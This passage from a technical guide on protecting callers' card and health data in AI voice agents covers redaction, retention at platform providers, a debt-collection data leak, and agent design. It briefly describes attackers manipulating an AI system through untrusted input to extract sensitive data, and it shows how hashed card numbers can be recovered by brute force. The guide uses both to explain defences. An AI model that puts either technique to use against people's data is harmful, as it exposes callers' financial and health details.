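This only works if the software knows in advance which answer to divert. In a cascade, the software can divert the answer after the agent has asked the question, because it controls which transcript goes to which model. A speech-to-speech model receives the sound directly, so the software has to redirect the caller's audio during the answer. In either design, the main model still receives sensitive details that the caller volunteers, such as a mention of dialysis while asking about the bill.

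### Checking what the agent passes on

The supplier can also filter tool calls after the model has written them. The program in *ToolMinimize* does this by removing unnecessary details or making them less specific. It gives each private detail a risk score, which is 0 if the tool needs the detail. Otherwise, the score is the detail's sensitivity (1 to 4) multiplied by the recipient's exposure (0.2 for software on the same device, up to 1 for an outside company without a data protection contract).

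If the agent writes "bill payment, customer on home dialysis" in the description sent to the payment company, the score is 4 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, because health data has a sensitivity of 4 and a company under contract has an exposure of 0.8. Deleting the mention of dialysis reduces the score to zero. Sending the same information to the priority register also scores zero, because the register needs it. The score therefore measures oversharing, and a tool call that scores zero can still contain health data.

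The program cut the total privacy exposure from 307 tool calls by three models by 81 to 92 percent. All the rewritten arguments remained valid for their tools, although this is a weaker test than completing whole tasks. The typical delay was under two milliseconds, which no caller would notice. But the program can remove only what it detects, and its basic version found just 43 percent of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. An optional language-analysis component raised this to 74 percent and added 26 milliseconds of delay. Filtering tool calls also leaves the sensitive details in the agent's context, so the agent can still say them aloud.

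### Memory between calls

Some agents save notes about a caller so that the next call can start where the last one ended. If someone else in the household calls from the same landline, an agent that loads notes by phone number might ask them about the first caller's dialysis. The supplier should link the notes to the customer's account and load them only after the identity check.

PCI SSC advises companies to protect each user's context and data from other users and other AI systems. If the supplier stores all notes in one searchable collection, its software should limit each search to the verified customer's notes before it runs. Telling the model to ignore other customers' notes would be too late, because they would already be in its context. The software should also start every call with an empty conversation history.

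The notes themselves can be short. "On the priority register" tells the next agent what it needs to know without naming the treatment.

### Three things that should not come together

According to Pogorelec, PCI SSC advised companies in its October 2026 guidance to avoid combining access to sensitive data, communication with the outside world, and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. With all three, an attacker can manipulate the system through its input and get sensitive data out. The advice concerns payment environments, but the reasoning applies equally to health data.

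A voice agent on a public phone line can hardly avoid two of the three, because callers can say anything and every spoken reply is communication with the outside world. A keypad menu would restrict the input, but it would also remove the need for a language model. That leaves access to sensitive data for the supplier to limit.

Where a task needs all three, the guidance recommends dividing the work among agents with different permissions. The electricity supplier could have one agent that talks to callers but can't access customer records, and a second component that reads the records but accepts only an account number and a request type from a fixed list. The second component doesn't have to be a language model, and shouldn't be one for simple lookups.

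The division achieves little if the agents share everything. *ToolMinimize* points out that an agent giving work to another typically sends the full conversation, even if the other agent needs only a small part. The second agent would then have both the customer records and the caller's unfiltered words, and could return the records to the agent on the phone. The supplier therefore has to restrict what passes between the agents as well as what each can access.

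### What the agent has to know about the dialysis

Separation doesn't work when the agent needs the sensitive detail to help the caller. *Minim* (2026), a filter for what agents see on a screen, accounts for this by scoring each element from 0 to 10 on its sensitivity and, separately, on how much the task needs it. In the electricity call, the dialysis would score high for sensitivity throughout, but its necessity score would be low while the caller pays the bill and high when the caller asks for priority service.

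The separate component can describe the dialysis to the main agent only as "medical equipment", which is enough to register the household. But that component and the speech recognition service still have to receive the caller's words, and the category is itself health data. If the caller asks what to do when the power fails halfway through a treatment, "medical equipment" is too vague for a useful answer. The main agent then needs the information about the dialysis, at least so that it can transfer the call to a person immediately.

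The supplier can still limit how long the detail stays in the context, as it can with a card's security code. Once the entry is in the register and the agent has answered any questions about the treatment, the software can replace the caller's remark in the conversation history with "priority service registered". If this happens within turn 6, the remark stays out of the context for the remaining 14 turns. The agent's replies may also need editing if they mention dialysis. After that, protecting the caller depends on what the companies store and whether they reuse it.

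## Detecting and removing sensitive speech from audio and transcripts

Some callers will read out a card number before keypad capture starts, or mention an illness while asking about a bill. Such remarks are usually handled by redaction, in which software finds the sensitive passages and removes, silences or replaces them. Redaction misses some passages because it relies on speech recognition, and it can start only after at least one system has received the words.

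### From word timings to silence

The software first transcribes the audio and notes when each word starts and ends. It then searches the text for sensitive passages, replaces each one with a marker, and silences the matching parts of the recording. *EgoEMS* (2025) describes this sequence for recordings of emergency medical care, with a beep or silence over each name and place. If the caller in the electricity call says "one two three" between 52.4 and 53.5 seconds, the edited transcript reads "the code is SECURITY_CODE" and the recording is silent for those 1.1 seconds.

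Word timings are estimates, and muting that starts a tenth of a second late leaves the beginning of the first digit of a spoken number audible. Cherry (2026) explains in *Introducing PII redaction for LiveKit Observability* that LiveKit avoids this by replacing the caller's whole turn with a soft tone. Developers can still read the rest of the turn in the transcript, but they can't check it against the audio of that turn.

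The simplest detectors look for a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row, and may then check whether the digits form a valid card number. According to *PIIBench* (2026), rule-based tools such as Microsoft's Presidio can find card numbers this way but fail on names in running text. To find names, developers use a classifier that has learned from human-labeled examples to label words based on their context.

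A language model can take more of the conversation into account, so it can treat "the fourteenth of March" as a date of birth because the agent has just asked for one. But the model has to receive the sensitive text, so a supplier that uses an outside model for redaction gives the data to one more company. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026) avoids this by running the model locally. One of its methods also generates new speech from the redacted transcript, which removes the speaker's voice as well as the sensitive words. The resulting recordings would suit software tests, but they couldn't prove what a caller had agreed to.

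Software can sometimes redact an answer based on which question the agent asked, without having to detect sensitive speech. Microsoft's *Announcing sensitive data redaction for voice AI agents* describes a system in which developers flag a variable as sensitive, and the system removes its value from recordings, transcripts and diagnostics. This suits an answer to "What is your date of birth?", but not a remark about dialysis in the middle of a billing question, because that remark doesn't belong to any variable.

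### Before the model, before storage or after the call

Redaction can run at three points in a call's path. For each point, the table shows what happens to a card number that the caller reads aloud to a cascade.

| When redaction runs | Delay for the caller | Who has received the digits by then | Unredacted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Milliseconds for detection, plus any wait for the rest of the number | Telephone provider and speech recognition service | The audio, unless other software redacts it |
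| Before storage | None | The model provider as well | A temporary copy in a buffer or intake service |
| After the call | None | Every company that handled the call | The original recording and transcript until redaction finishes, and any copies made before then |

Only the first option keeps the number out of the model's context. Some speech recognition services offer it as a setting. Telnyx's *Redaction* describes one that replaces card numbers, US Social Security numbers or all numbers in a live transcript. It redacts both the provisional text sent while the caller is still talking and the final text. But it works only with Deepgram, and other recognition engines ignore it. If the supplier switches engines without retesting, card numbers could start reaching the model without anyone noticing.

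Detection takes little time. Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak (2026), in *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization*, measured 4 to 46 milliseconds for five detectors. Waiting for the rest of a number takes much longer. When a caller says "4111" and pauses, the digits could be an amount or the start of a card number. The software can hold the text back until the caller continues, which slows every answer that contains a number, or remove all numbers, which prevents the agent from taking an account number. A workable compromise is to let digits through only when the agent has just asked for a number, and only up to the expected length.

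To keep sensitive speech from a speech-to-speech model, the software would have to delay the audio, transcribe it, and pass it on without the sensitive parts. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes Trustera, a system that redacts live call-center conversations in roughly this way. Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak built a system that generates a new voice from the redacted text, with a typical delay of 717 milliseconds, nearly all of it from speech recognition. An extra 0.7 seconds before every reply would make a phone conversation noticeably slower.

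Redaction before storage doesn't slow the call. LiveKit's agents send unredacted recordings and transcripts to an intake service, which redacts them and passes them to storage, where they stay for 30 days. Telnyx added a similar function in November 2026. According to *Telnyx Redacts Call Recordings Before They Ever Reach Storage* (2026), it silences sensitive details before the recording is saved. Both systems redact these details only after the agent has received them.

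Products that redact after the call differ in what they change. CallScaler's *Sensitive Data Redaction (PII)* describes a process that starts when the call ends and replaces the original recording with a beeped version. Dialpad's *PII Redaction* covers only numbers and mutes them in the audio after a short analysis. Aircall redacts the transcript but leaves the recording unchanged, so anyone who plays it can still hear card numbers. Google Cloud's *Call redaction*, despite its name, is manual pause-and-resume.

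Redaction after the call doesn't suit security codes because the ban on storing them usually takes effect during the call, when the bank responds to the payment request. Keeping an unredacted recording on disk after that point breaks the rule, even if software silences the code ten minutes later. NICE's *Redaction Profiles* describes a setting that restricts playback until redaction finishes. This keeps employees from hearing the code but doesn't remove it from storage.

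### How callers say card numbers

A detector that looks for sixteen digits in a row works well on typed text, but callers rarely give them that way. The table shows what can happen to the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111.

| What happens | What the detector receives | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| The caller pauses after each group | Four pieces of four digits | Join neighboring pieces before searching |
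| The caller says "four, triple one, double one" | Words and too few digits | Convert "double" and "triple" into digits |
| The caller says "um" or "let me see" | Digits with words between them | Skip fillers |
| The caller says "1112, sorry, 1111" | Twenty digits, four of them wrong | Remove the whole stretch |
| The speech recognition service drops a digit | Fifteen digits | Accept shorter and longer numbers |
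| The service gets a digit wrong | Sixteen digits that aren't a valid card number | Remove them anyway |

Speech recognition services also differ in how they write numbers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems on English scripts containing 276 numbers written as digits. Qwen's system wrote 68 percent of them as words, Meta's 47 percent and GPT-Live 45 percent, while others usually kept the digits. The same detector could therefore work with one service and fail with another.

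When an agent mishears a number, the caller repeats it, and each attempt leaves another copy to find. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that an agent in telecom calls often misrecognized phone numbers and asked for them again, even when callers gave them in the requested format. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), agents that noticed an error while checking a detail with the caller corrected it only 24 to 37 percent of the time, although the simulated caller spelled everything accurately.

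### Wrong digits and the Luhn checksum

The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the card issuer calculates from the others using the Luhn algorithm. To test a number, software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds the results to the remaining digits, and the total must be a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes the test.

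If the speech recognition service writes the eighth digit as a 9, the total rises to 38 and the test fails. Any single wrong digit makes a valid number fail, because changing one digit never changes the total by a multiple of 10. A detector that accepts only valid numbers would therefore leave 4111 1119 1111 1111 in the transcript.

The wrong digit offers little protection. There are 144 ways to change one digit of a sixteen-digit number, nine for each position, but only 16 of them, one per position, make the total a multiple of 10 again. One of those 16 restores the real number. An attacker may not even need to try them, because the recording still contains the correct digits. The software didn't silence the audio because the detector found nothing in the text.

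Transcription errors in card numbers would be common even with good speech recognition. If a service gets each digit right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, about 15 percent of sixteen-digit card numbers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

In practice, errors tend to cluster. *Using Text Injection to Improve Recognition of Personal Identifiers in Speech* (Blau, Agrawal and colleagues at Google, 2023) reports a test on random digit sequences read by voice actors. The best model got 2 percent of the characters wrong but 95.2 percent of the sequences completely right. If errors at that rate were independent, only about 82 percent of ten-digit sequences would be free of mistakes. So the 15 percent figure is probably too high when a service that is right 99 percent of the time transcribes clear speech.

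On synthetic speech, the same model got 97.1 percent of ordinary digit sequences right but only 70.4 percent of those with repeated digits. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 has fifteen 1s in a row, so it is a strange choice for testing spoken redaction. The supplier should also test with other numbers, read by different people at their normal speed.

Only one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes the checksum, so a number that passes is very likely to be a card number. But a number that fails may still be a card number with a mistake in it. Few callers to an electricity supplier read out sixteen digits except to give a card number, so the supplier can remove every long number and accept occasionally losing a harmless one.

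A detector that misses a small share of card numbers can still leave many in storage. Suppose the supplier takes 100,000 payment calls a month and callers read out the card number in 5 percent of them, or 5,000 calls. A detector that finds 98 percent of these numbers leaves 100 in storage every month. If the detector flags only numbers with a valid checksum but is otherwise perfect, and the transcription service gets 99 percent of digits right with independent errors, about 740 remain.

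### Measured detection rates

The 98 percent in this example is an assumption, and published results for other kinds of personal data are mostly lower. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of sensitive items a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Test | Material | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Kacprzak and colleagues | Correct transcripts of short spoken commands | 82.6 to 87.5 |
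| Kacprzak and colleagues | The same commands, transcribed live in short pieces | 48.3 to 54.8 |
| Roller and colleagues | Written dialogs in 11 languages | 89.3 |
| Roller and colleagues | The same dialogs, turned into speech and transcribed | 85.5 |
| Roller and colleagues | Ten real phone calls in English and German | 72.6 |

Kacprzak and colleagues looked for mentions of people, email addresses, dates and times, places and relationships. Their scores fell by more than 30 points, partly because 24 percent of the words in the live transcripts were wrong. The measure is also strict. It counts a detected name as a failure if the speech recognition software misspelled it, even though a redactor would still have removed it. With credit for near matches, the scores still fell, from 85–90 to 63–69.

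*DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) used invented conversations, such as emergency calls and insurance inquiries, and counted overlapping matches as correct. Speech recognition lowered its detector's score by only about four points, probably because the synthetic voices were clear and the detector received whole sentences along with the ones around them. The phone calls in the last row were real conversations between friends and relatives, who speak less tidily. Redaction usually requires only finding a sensitive passage, not naming its type, and by that measure the detector scored 83.5 on those calls.

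In both studies, detectors did better on complete, correct text than on live or spontaneous speech. To protect the model's context, a supplier has to work with short pieces of live text. For stored calls, it can transcribe the whole conversation again with a slower, more accurate service before redacting it. Larger models don't necessarily help. In a simulated live test by Kacprzak and colleagues, a small classifier scored 61.2 in 6 milliseconds, while a language model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.3 in 46 milliseconds. *RedactionBench* (2026) also found that small language models trained for the task did worse than even smaller classifiers.

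Exact details are especially prone to transcription errors. For *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) recorded 85 people reading invented details in English and transcribed the recordings with 19 systems. Across all systems, the transcripts had 87.3 percent of account numbers, product codes and other identifiers right. The typical system got only 55 percent of postal addresses right. The system with the fewest wrong words overall ranked twelfth on exact details, so the supplier can't rely on the general error rate to choose a speech recognition service.

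A misheard address often still looks like an address, so these figures don't directly measure missed redactions. But some errors hide the item completely. In an example from Blau and colleagues, "Oliver Barry Matthews is adamant" became "All of our bearing math uses adamant". No detector could find a name in that text, but the recording still contains it. Background noise makes this more likely. With several people talking in the background, the systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* got between 38.7 and 94.9 percent of words wrong, mostly by leaving them out. A person listening to the recording might still understand some of the missing words.

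Results also depend on the language. On the written dialogs, Roller and colleagues' detector scored 95.1 in English, 88.1 in Hindi and 82.9 in Arabic when the scoring ignored the type of data. Commercial products can have larger gaps. WhatConverts' *Supported Languages for Call Transcription and PCI Redaction* lists seven languages for transcription but only English for card redaction. A card number spoken in French would therefore appear unredacted in a searchable transcript.

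There is much less evidence on accents. Baumgartner and colleagues consider their 85 speakers too few for detailed comparisons between groups, and Roller and colleagues used synthetic voices for their speech test. The supplier would have to measure this with people who speak like its own callers.

Redaction categories can leave out health data. None of LiveKit's ten groups of personal data covers health, and the 19 types in the study by Roller and colleagues include medication, as a product, but not illnesses. A redactor with standard settings would probably remove the caller's name and leave "I'm on home dialysis". The supplier needs a detector with a category for medical details, and has to test it separately.

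### When redaction makes speech recognition worse

Training a speech recognition model on redacted recordings can make it worse at transcribing the kinds of words that were removed, because the recordings contain few examples of them. Blau and colleagues took a model that had learned mostly from online videos and added 5,000 hours of doctors' dictations to its training data. Silence replaced names, dates and other identifying details in the dictations. The model then got 3.3 percent of words wrong on simulated medical notes, down from 14.7 percent. But it transcribed only 53 percent of names correctly, down from 59 percent, and 64 percent of dates, down from 72 percent.

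The researchers then replaced each marker in the redacted transcripts with a random name, date, age or number, and used the resulting text as extra training data without any audio. A separate part of the model stretched this text to the length that speech would have and passed it to the layers that also process sound, so the model could learn to predict names and dates in medical sentences. Recognition of names rose to 61 percent and of dates to 77 percent, both higher than before the medical recordings were added.

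Text doesn't fully replace the missing speech. When the researchers trained a model only on the redacted dictations, it recognized 1 percent of names and 28 percent of dates. Adding the text raised these figures to 18 and 58 percent.

Training a speech recognition model on redacted calls could make redaction progressively worse. The model transcribes names less accurately, so the detector misses more of them, and more names stay in the next set of recordings. Adding invented details to the text is an easy way to limit this without using anyone's real data.

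### The dispute over redaction and scope

Companies that sell redaction often present it as a way to reduce how many systems the payment card rules cover. NVIDIA's *How do I build a PCI DSS-compliant call recording and transcription pipeline* recommends that companies transcribe calls on their own machines and have a language model remove card details before archiving the transcripts. NVIDIA argues that this reduces the archive's scope under the rules because the archive then contains no card data, but acknowledges that the rules cover recordings with payment details.

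Weir, writing for the voice-agent company 365agents in *PCI DSS SAQ D*, says the company masks keypad tones and replaces spoken card numbers with placeholders in the transcript and downstream systems. Weir tells customers that they can therefore complete one of two simpler self-assessment questionnaires, SAQ A or SAQ A-EP, instead of the full SAQ D.

Shankaran, the founder of CallSphere, considers only two designs safe: keypad masking and transfer to a separate payment line. Shankaran says spoken card numbers "should be presumed in scope".

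All three have products to sell, but Shankaran is right about the systems that receive the speech, because processing card data is enough to put them in scope. A speech recognition service has to transcribe the digits before a detector can find them, and the detector has to receive them before it can remove them. Bland AI, which also sells voice agents, likewise says that raw audio reaches speech recognition before any redaction rule runs.

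Invoca says it redacts data in memory before any of it is written to disk, and that unredacted audio and text never reach its servers or its transcription partners. The first claim is plausible and would be an advantage, because it leaves no unredacted file to delete. The second can't be literally true if Invoca's own software detects the words, since that software has to run on some computer.

NVIDIA's design has the same limitation. It avoids sending audio to another company, but the supplier's own transcription servers and language model process card numbers, which brings those systems into scope instead.

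Whether the systems that come after redaction are in PCI scope depends on how many card numbers get through. An archive could be out of scope if it received no card data and had no connection to systems that do. If redaction misses 100 numbers a month, the archive stores card data. PCI SSC allows a company to delete card data that arrives through the wrong channel and take steps to prevent a recurrence, but it is hard to rely on this allowance when card numbers get through several times a day.

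The same problem affects the questionnaires that Weir recommends. Weir says SAQ A is for merchants who outsource card data completely, but a merchant no longer does so if missed card numbers come back in transcripts. SAQ A-EP is for online shops with a partly outsourced payment page, so it doesn't seem to fit phone payments. The electricity supplier should ask its acquirer before relying on either questionnaire.

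Redaction is still worth having alongside keypad masking, because it removes most of the numbers that callers read out unasked. To find out how many it misses, the supplier could have different people read invented card numbers in 1,000 test calls. If the software misses 20 of them, the true detection rate is probably between 97 and 99 percent for callers like these. The testers have to compare the results with the numbers they read out and listen to the recordings, because searching the transcripts with the same detector would miss the same numbers.

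## Recordings, transcripts and debugging logs

Redaction leaves some sensitive speech behind, so the electricity supplier also has to find out where copies of each call are stored and when they are deleted. Each company that handles the call sets its own retention periods. The table assumes that the supplier runs its agent on Vapi with an OpenAI model and keeps the default settings. Most of the details come from Vapi's *Call recording* and OpenAI's documentation of its data controls.

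| Store | Who holds it | What it contains | How long it lasts | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Vapi | The whole call as sound | 14 days on the standard plan | The supplier |
| Transcript | Vapi | Every word as text | 14 days on the standard plan | The supplier |
| Model provider's log | OpenAI | Prompts, replies and the results of misuse checks | Up to 30 days | OpenAI, if it approves the supplier's request |
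| Trace | Vapi | A detailed log of the call and a copy of its network traffic | Depends on the supplier's plan | The supplier |
| Tool-call arguments | Vapi, OpenAI and whoever runs the tool | €120; "home dialysis" | A different period at each company | Nobody can switch off every copy |
| Call summary | The supplier, in its customer database | A few sentences about the call | Until the supplier deletes it | The supplier |
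| Analytics | Vapi and the supplier | Call history, cost and delays | Stays at Vapi even under its strictest setting | The supplier, for its own copy |
| Backups | The supplier and its cloud company | Copies of any of the above | Until the backup expires | The supplier |

### Recordings and transcripts

The 14-day figure is uncertain. It comes from a support reply to Nate in *Enterprise Compliance Documentation Request*, which says that calls on the standard plan stay "visible" for 14 days. That may not mean they are deleted afterward, since a recording that no longer appears on a dashboard can still exist on a server.

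In *Follow up compliance clarifications needed urgent*, a customer who couldn't find this period in Vapi's terms of service or public documentation asked where it was specified. For Vapi's HIPAA mode, named after the US health privacy law, support had mentioned deletion after 7 to 90 days, but the customer understood from the documentation that this mode stored nothing. Vapi's *HIPAA Compliance* now states that recordings, transcripts and logs still go into Vapi's private storage in this mode unless the customer sets up its own. The supplier should get all these periods written into its processor contract.

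Vapi says it stores calls by default to improve the quality of its service. Because this purpose is Vapi's and not the supplier's, Vapi may be a controller for that use. The supplier needs its own reason to leave default storage on.

Besides its 30-day storage for debugging, LiveKit has a separate recording feature that writes to the customer's own storage. *How we handle Zero Data Retention (ZDR) in LiveKit* (Blumenfeld, 2026) says that LiveKit deletes its interim files as soon as the upload finishes. According to a reply to royibernthal in *Full audio_recording_path from session report + indefinite storage*, the agent first writes the audio to a temporary file on the machine it runs on. If that machine belongs to the supplier, the supplier has to check that this file is deleted too.

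With GPT-Live, the developer chooses at the start of each session whether OpenAI stores it. Storage is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Live conversations*. If the developer turns it on, OpenAI keeps the recording for 30 days and has no public function for deleting the stored session sooner. The GDPR expects erasure without undue delay, but a supplier that receives an erasure request the day after the call would have to ask OpenAI for help or wait the remaining 29 days.

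Some short retention periods apply to only one copy. Google Cloud's *Call Recording* describes a call center service that copies each recording to the customer's CRM, a database of customer records, and then deletes the original from the phone carrier's platform. The original lasts at most seven days, even if the upload fails, but the copy stays in the CRM until the supplier removes it.

Packet captures, which are copies of a call's network traffic, are the easiest record to overlook. Engineers use them to find out why a caller's voice was choppy or missing, and Vapi makes one of every phone call by default. Silencing a card number in the recording doesn't remove it from the packet capture. If the phone line sends key presses as data packets, the capture may also contain the digits a caller enters, and a search of the transcripts won't find them.

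### The model provider's logs

Besides its misuse logs, OpenAI stores "application state", the data a feature needs to work, such as earlier replies that a developer can retrieve. The table shows both kinds of data for the services a voice agent is likely to use.

| OpenAI service | Misuse log | Application state | Eligible for zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription of audio files | None | None | Yes |
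| Speech synthesis | 30 days | None | Yes |
| Custom voices | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Speech-to-speech models (Realtime) | 30 days | None | Yes |
| GPT-Live | 30 days | None, or 30 days for a stored session | Yes, without stored sessions |
| Text models (Responses) | 30 days | At least 30 days unless the developer switches it off | Yes, with exceptions |
| Stored conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |

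In a cascade that uses the Responses service with its default settings, the caller's remark about dialysis therefore ends up in both kinds of storage. Each stored request contains the conversation so far, so the remark appears there repeatedly.

Developers can remove the application state themselves by setting "store" to false. Only OpenAI can exclude content from the misuse log, and it must first approve the customer for one of two arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes the content from the log, but a copy remains in the application state if a developer forgets to set "store" to false. Zero Data Retention also overrides that setting, which makes it safer for a company with many developers. A European supplier that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe needs approval for one of these arrangements anyway.

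Neither version necessarily removes the prompt cache, which lets OpenAI reuse the model's calculations for earlier turns when a conversation continues. OpenAI stores these calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that runs the model. With GPT-5.5, customers can't restrict this cache to memory. The cached values are not text, but they derive from it, so the question about security codes is as unsettled for them as it is for the model's context.

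### Traces and tool calls

A trace usually consists of spans, one for each step the agent takes, such as a request to the model or a call to a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard that many debugging tools share, has conventions for what a span about generative AI should contain. By default, software that follows them records details such as the model's name, the number of tokens and any error, but not the instructions, prompts or replies. Developers can opt in to recording that text in the span, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also opt-in.

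Voice platforms, by contrast, tend to collect call data by default. Vapi turns on detailed call logs for every assistant, and LiveKit's agents automatically upload each session's audio. On the agent platform DronaHQ, the trace includes the transcript, log and recording if the developer has enabled them. A supplier could therefore follow the OpenTelemetry conventions fully in its own software while its platform keeps the entire conversation.

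OpenAI warns that tracing for its speech-to-speech service doesn't yet comply with its European data residency option, so a supplier that has chosen European storage for a call could still have the trace stored outside Europe.

A developer who turns on opt-in text capture to investigate a fault may forget to turn it off. The supplier's software can keep capture from staying on by making the setting expire after a day.

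Tool-call arguments spread further than the rest of the conversation because the company that runs the tool gets a copy. If the agent uses an outside tool through MCP, a common way of connecting models to other services, the tool provider's retention policy applies to whatever the model sends. The supplier's own tools can also leave extra copies, because web servers commonly log the URL of each request. A tool that puts the caller's date of birth in the URL leaves it in a log that nobody expects to contain customer data. Sending the date in the request body usually avoids this.

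### Summaries, analytics and backups

The call summary is the shortest record, but the supplier often keeps it longest because it stays in the customer's file for as long as the person remains a customer. For results stored in HIPAA mode, Vapi recommends yes-or-no outcomes, broad categories and satisfaction scores, and rules out diagnoses, treatment details, card details and names. The same advice works well for call summaries. For the electricity call, "Paid: yes. Priority service: registered" would be enough.

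Analytics contain personal data, such as a phone number and the time of a call, even though they contain no speech. The line that someone called can also reveal something about their health if the supplier has a separate number for people who depend on medical equipment.

Backups extend all the other retention periods. Suppose the supplier deletes recordings after 30 days and keeps each nightly backup for 90. The last backup that includes a given recording expires 120 days after the call. Restoring a backup after a failure also restores calls the supplier had already deleted, so the supplier needs a list of deleted call numbers to delete those calls again.

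Another method is to encrypt each call with its own key and keep the keys out of long-lived backups. Destroying a key then makes every copy of that call unreadable at once. This suits recordings and transcripts, but not security codes.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Providers apply zero data retention (ZDR) to different things, and Blumenfeld acknowledges that it is neither a certification nor a standard test. The table covers OpenAI and LiveKit, as well as the settings described in Vapi's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* and by the voice agent platform Phonic.

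| Provider | What it stops keeping | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts and replies in misuse logs, and stored responses | Content in services that aren't eligible, and cached calculations |
| Vapi | Recordings, transcripts, summaries and detailed logs | Call history, cost and delays, and any copies in the customer's own storage |
| LiveKit | Data sent to the speech and language models it offers | Transcripts and audio in the debugging feature, for 30 days |
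| Phonic | The conversation, once it has sent the final transcript to the customer | That transcript, wherever the customer puts it |

LiveKit applies ZDR by default to every model it resells, and requires the model providers not to retain, log or train on requests. But even when an agent runs entirely on ZDR models, LiveKit's own debugging feature can store everything the caller says. Blumenfeld openly says that retention is the purpose of that feature. A manager who hears only that the agent "is ZDR" could easily not realize that LiveKit may be storing the calls.

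On Vapi, the setting covers only what Vapi keeps, so the supplier also has to arrange zero data retention (ZDR) with the model provider, which keeps its own log. Phonic extends the restriction to its providers. It uses OpenAI under a ZDR agreement, selects Deepgram's no-storage configuration and disables call recording at LiveKit and Twilio. Some models aren't available in this mode because their providers have no equivalent.

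Call content often remains in the customer's own systems. When a call ends, both Vapi and Phonic send the customer's application a message that can contain the full transcript. If the application logs every message it receives, it stores the transcript too. Vapi can also deliver recordings to the customer's own cloud storage while zero data retention (ZDR) is on, but its dashboard then shows blank links. An employee who sees them may conclude that no recording exists and leave it out when a caller asks for a copy of their data.

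Even under Vapi's ZDR, developers can force it to store particular results of its call analysis with a setting called "forceStoreOnHipaaEnabled". Despite its name, the setting works under ZDR as well as in HIPAA mode. The two modes can't be used together, so a supplier that switches from HIPAA mode to ZDR should check for old uses of this setting.

OpenAI's commitment is also conditional, because the company can declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after giving written notice. Under one alternative to ZDR, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs that are normally closed to human reviewers. Under the other, reserved for severe risks, employees may read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI currently offers neither alternative for its speech-to-speech models or GPT-Live.

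A newer version of ZDR requires the customer to store more. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced automated checks that look for misuse across several related interactions, because some risks don't show in a single request. OpenAI runs these checks on content in storage that the customer controls, and its staff receive only the type and severity of the risk. A supplier that adopts this version has to keep prompts it might otherwise have deleted at once, and would need a purpose, a legal basis and a deletion date for them under the GDPR.

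### The Credit Nirvana recordings

Credit Nirvana sells debt-collection software to lenders in India, including AI agents that phone borrowers about overdue loans. In 2026, the independent researcher Eaton Zveare found that outsiders could access Credit Nirvana's stored call recordings without logging in. David (2026) describes the case in *AI Debt Collection Flaws*, based on Zveare's write-up and WIRED's report.

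The AI call center had a web page with a login screen. The page's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained an API key, a secret that programs send to prove they have permission. The server accepted the key and ignored the login. After a few edits to the page's code, Zveare could skip the login screen.

The system held 315,000 recorded calls with customers of one lender, Aditya Birla Capital Finance, along with transcripts and analysis. It also showed the AI's recommended next step for each borrower. According to WIRED, an attacker could have managed the agents and directed calling campaigns, so the flaw put borrowers at risk of fraudulent calls from the debt collector's own system.

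Zveare found a second flaw in the company's main platform. The platform returned a list of more than 10,000 users without requiring a login. It also identified users by the username in each request and never checked the accompanying login token, so anyone could use a made-up token to open any account, including an administrator's. This exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports.

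Zveare reported both flaws to CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, on 30 May 2026. CERT-In asked for a video demonstration on 1 June, and Credit Nirvana fixed both flaws on 2 June, the day it learned of them. CERT-In published its notice in October, with severity scores of 8.7 and 9.3 out of 10, and Zveare disclosed the flaws publicly on 18 November. David found no report that anyone else had used the flaws. Credit Nirvana and its parent company, Perfios, didn't answer WIRED's questions.

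Encrypting the recordings on disk would not have helped. Redaction would have removed some details, but even the fact that a particular person is behind on a loan is sensitive. Deleting the recordings sooner would have been the most reliable way to limit the exposure. If the 315,000 calls had come in evenly over a year, a 30-day limit would have left about 26,000 of them to find.

When callers pay by phone, recordings can capture their card details. IBTimes UK's *Thousands of credit card details exposed* reported on an earlier leak of about 400,000 audio files from a US marketing firm. In one call from November 2015, an operator says the conversation is being recorded, and the caller then confirms a home address and a full card number.

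Vapi has since tightened access to its archive. According to Vapi's *Retrieve call artifacts*, customers now have to request each recording, log or packet capture with a private key, and they receive a download link that soon expires. Vapi warns customers not to expose the key, and a customer that put it in the code of a web page would repeat Credit Nirvana's mistake.

### Why a hashed card number is easy to recover

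Developers sometimes need to see whether two log entries concern the same card. To avoid logging the number, they may log a hash of it, since the same number always produces the same hash. No practical method reverses the hash directly, but an attacker can recover the number by hashing every possible card number until one of the results matches.

A log that stores a hash of a card number often also shows most of the digits. Suppose an entry for the electricity call shows the first six digits, 411111, the last four, 1111, and a hash of the whole number. The six missing digits have a million possible combinations. One in ten of these passes the Luhn checksum, which leaves 100,000 candidates. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in a hundredth of a second.

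Leaving out the first six digits helps less than it seems, because those digits identify the issuer, and most callers to a national electricity supplier have cards from the same few banks. With 50 likely beginnings, the attacker has to try five million numbers, which takes the same computer half a second. Without knowing the likely beginnings, the attacker would have to try all 100 billion valid numbers that end in 1111, which would take almost three hours.

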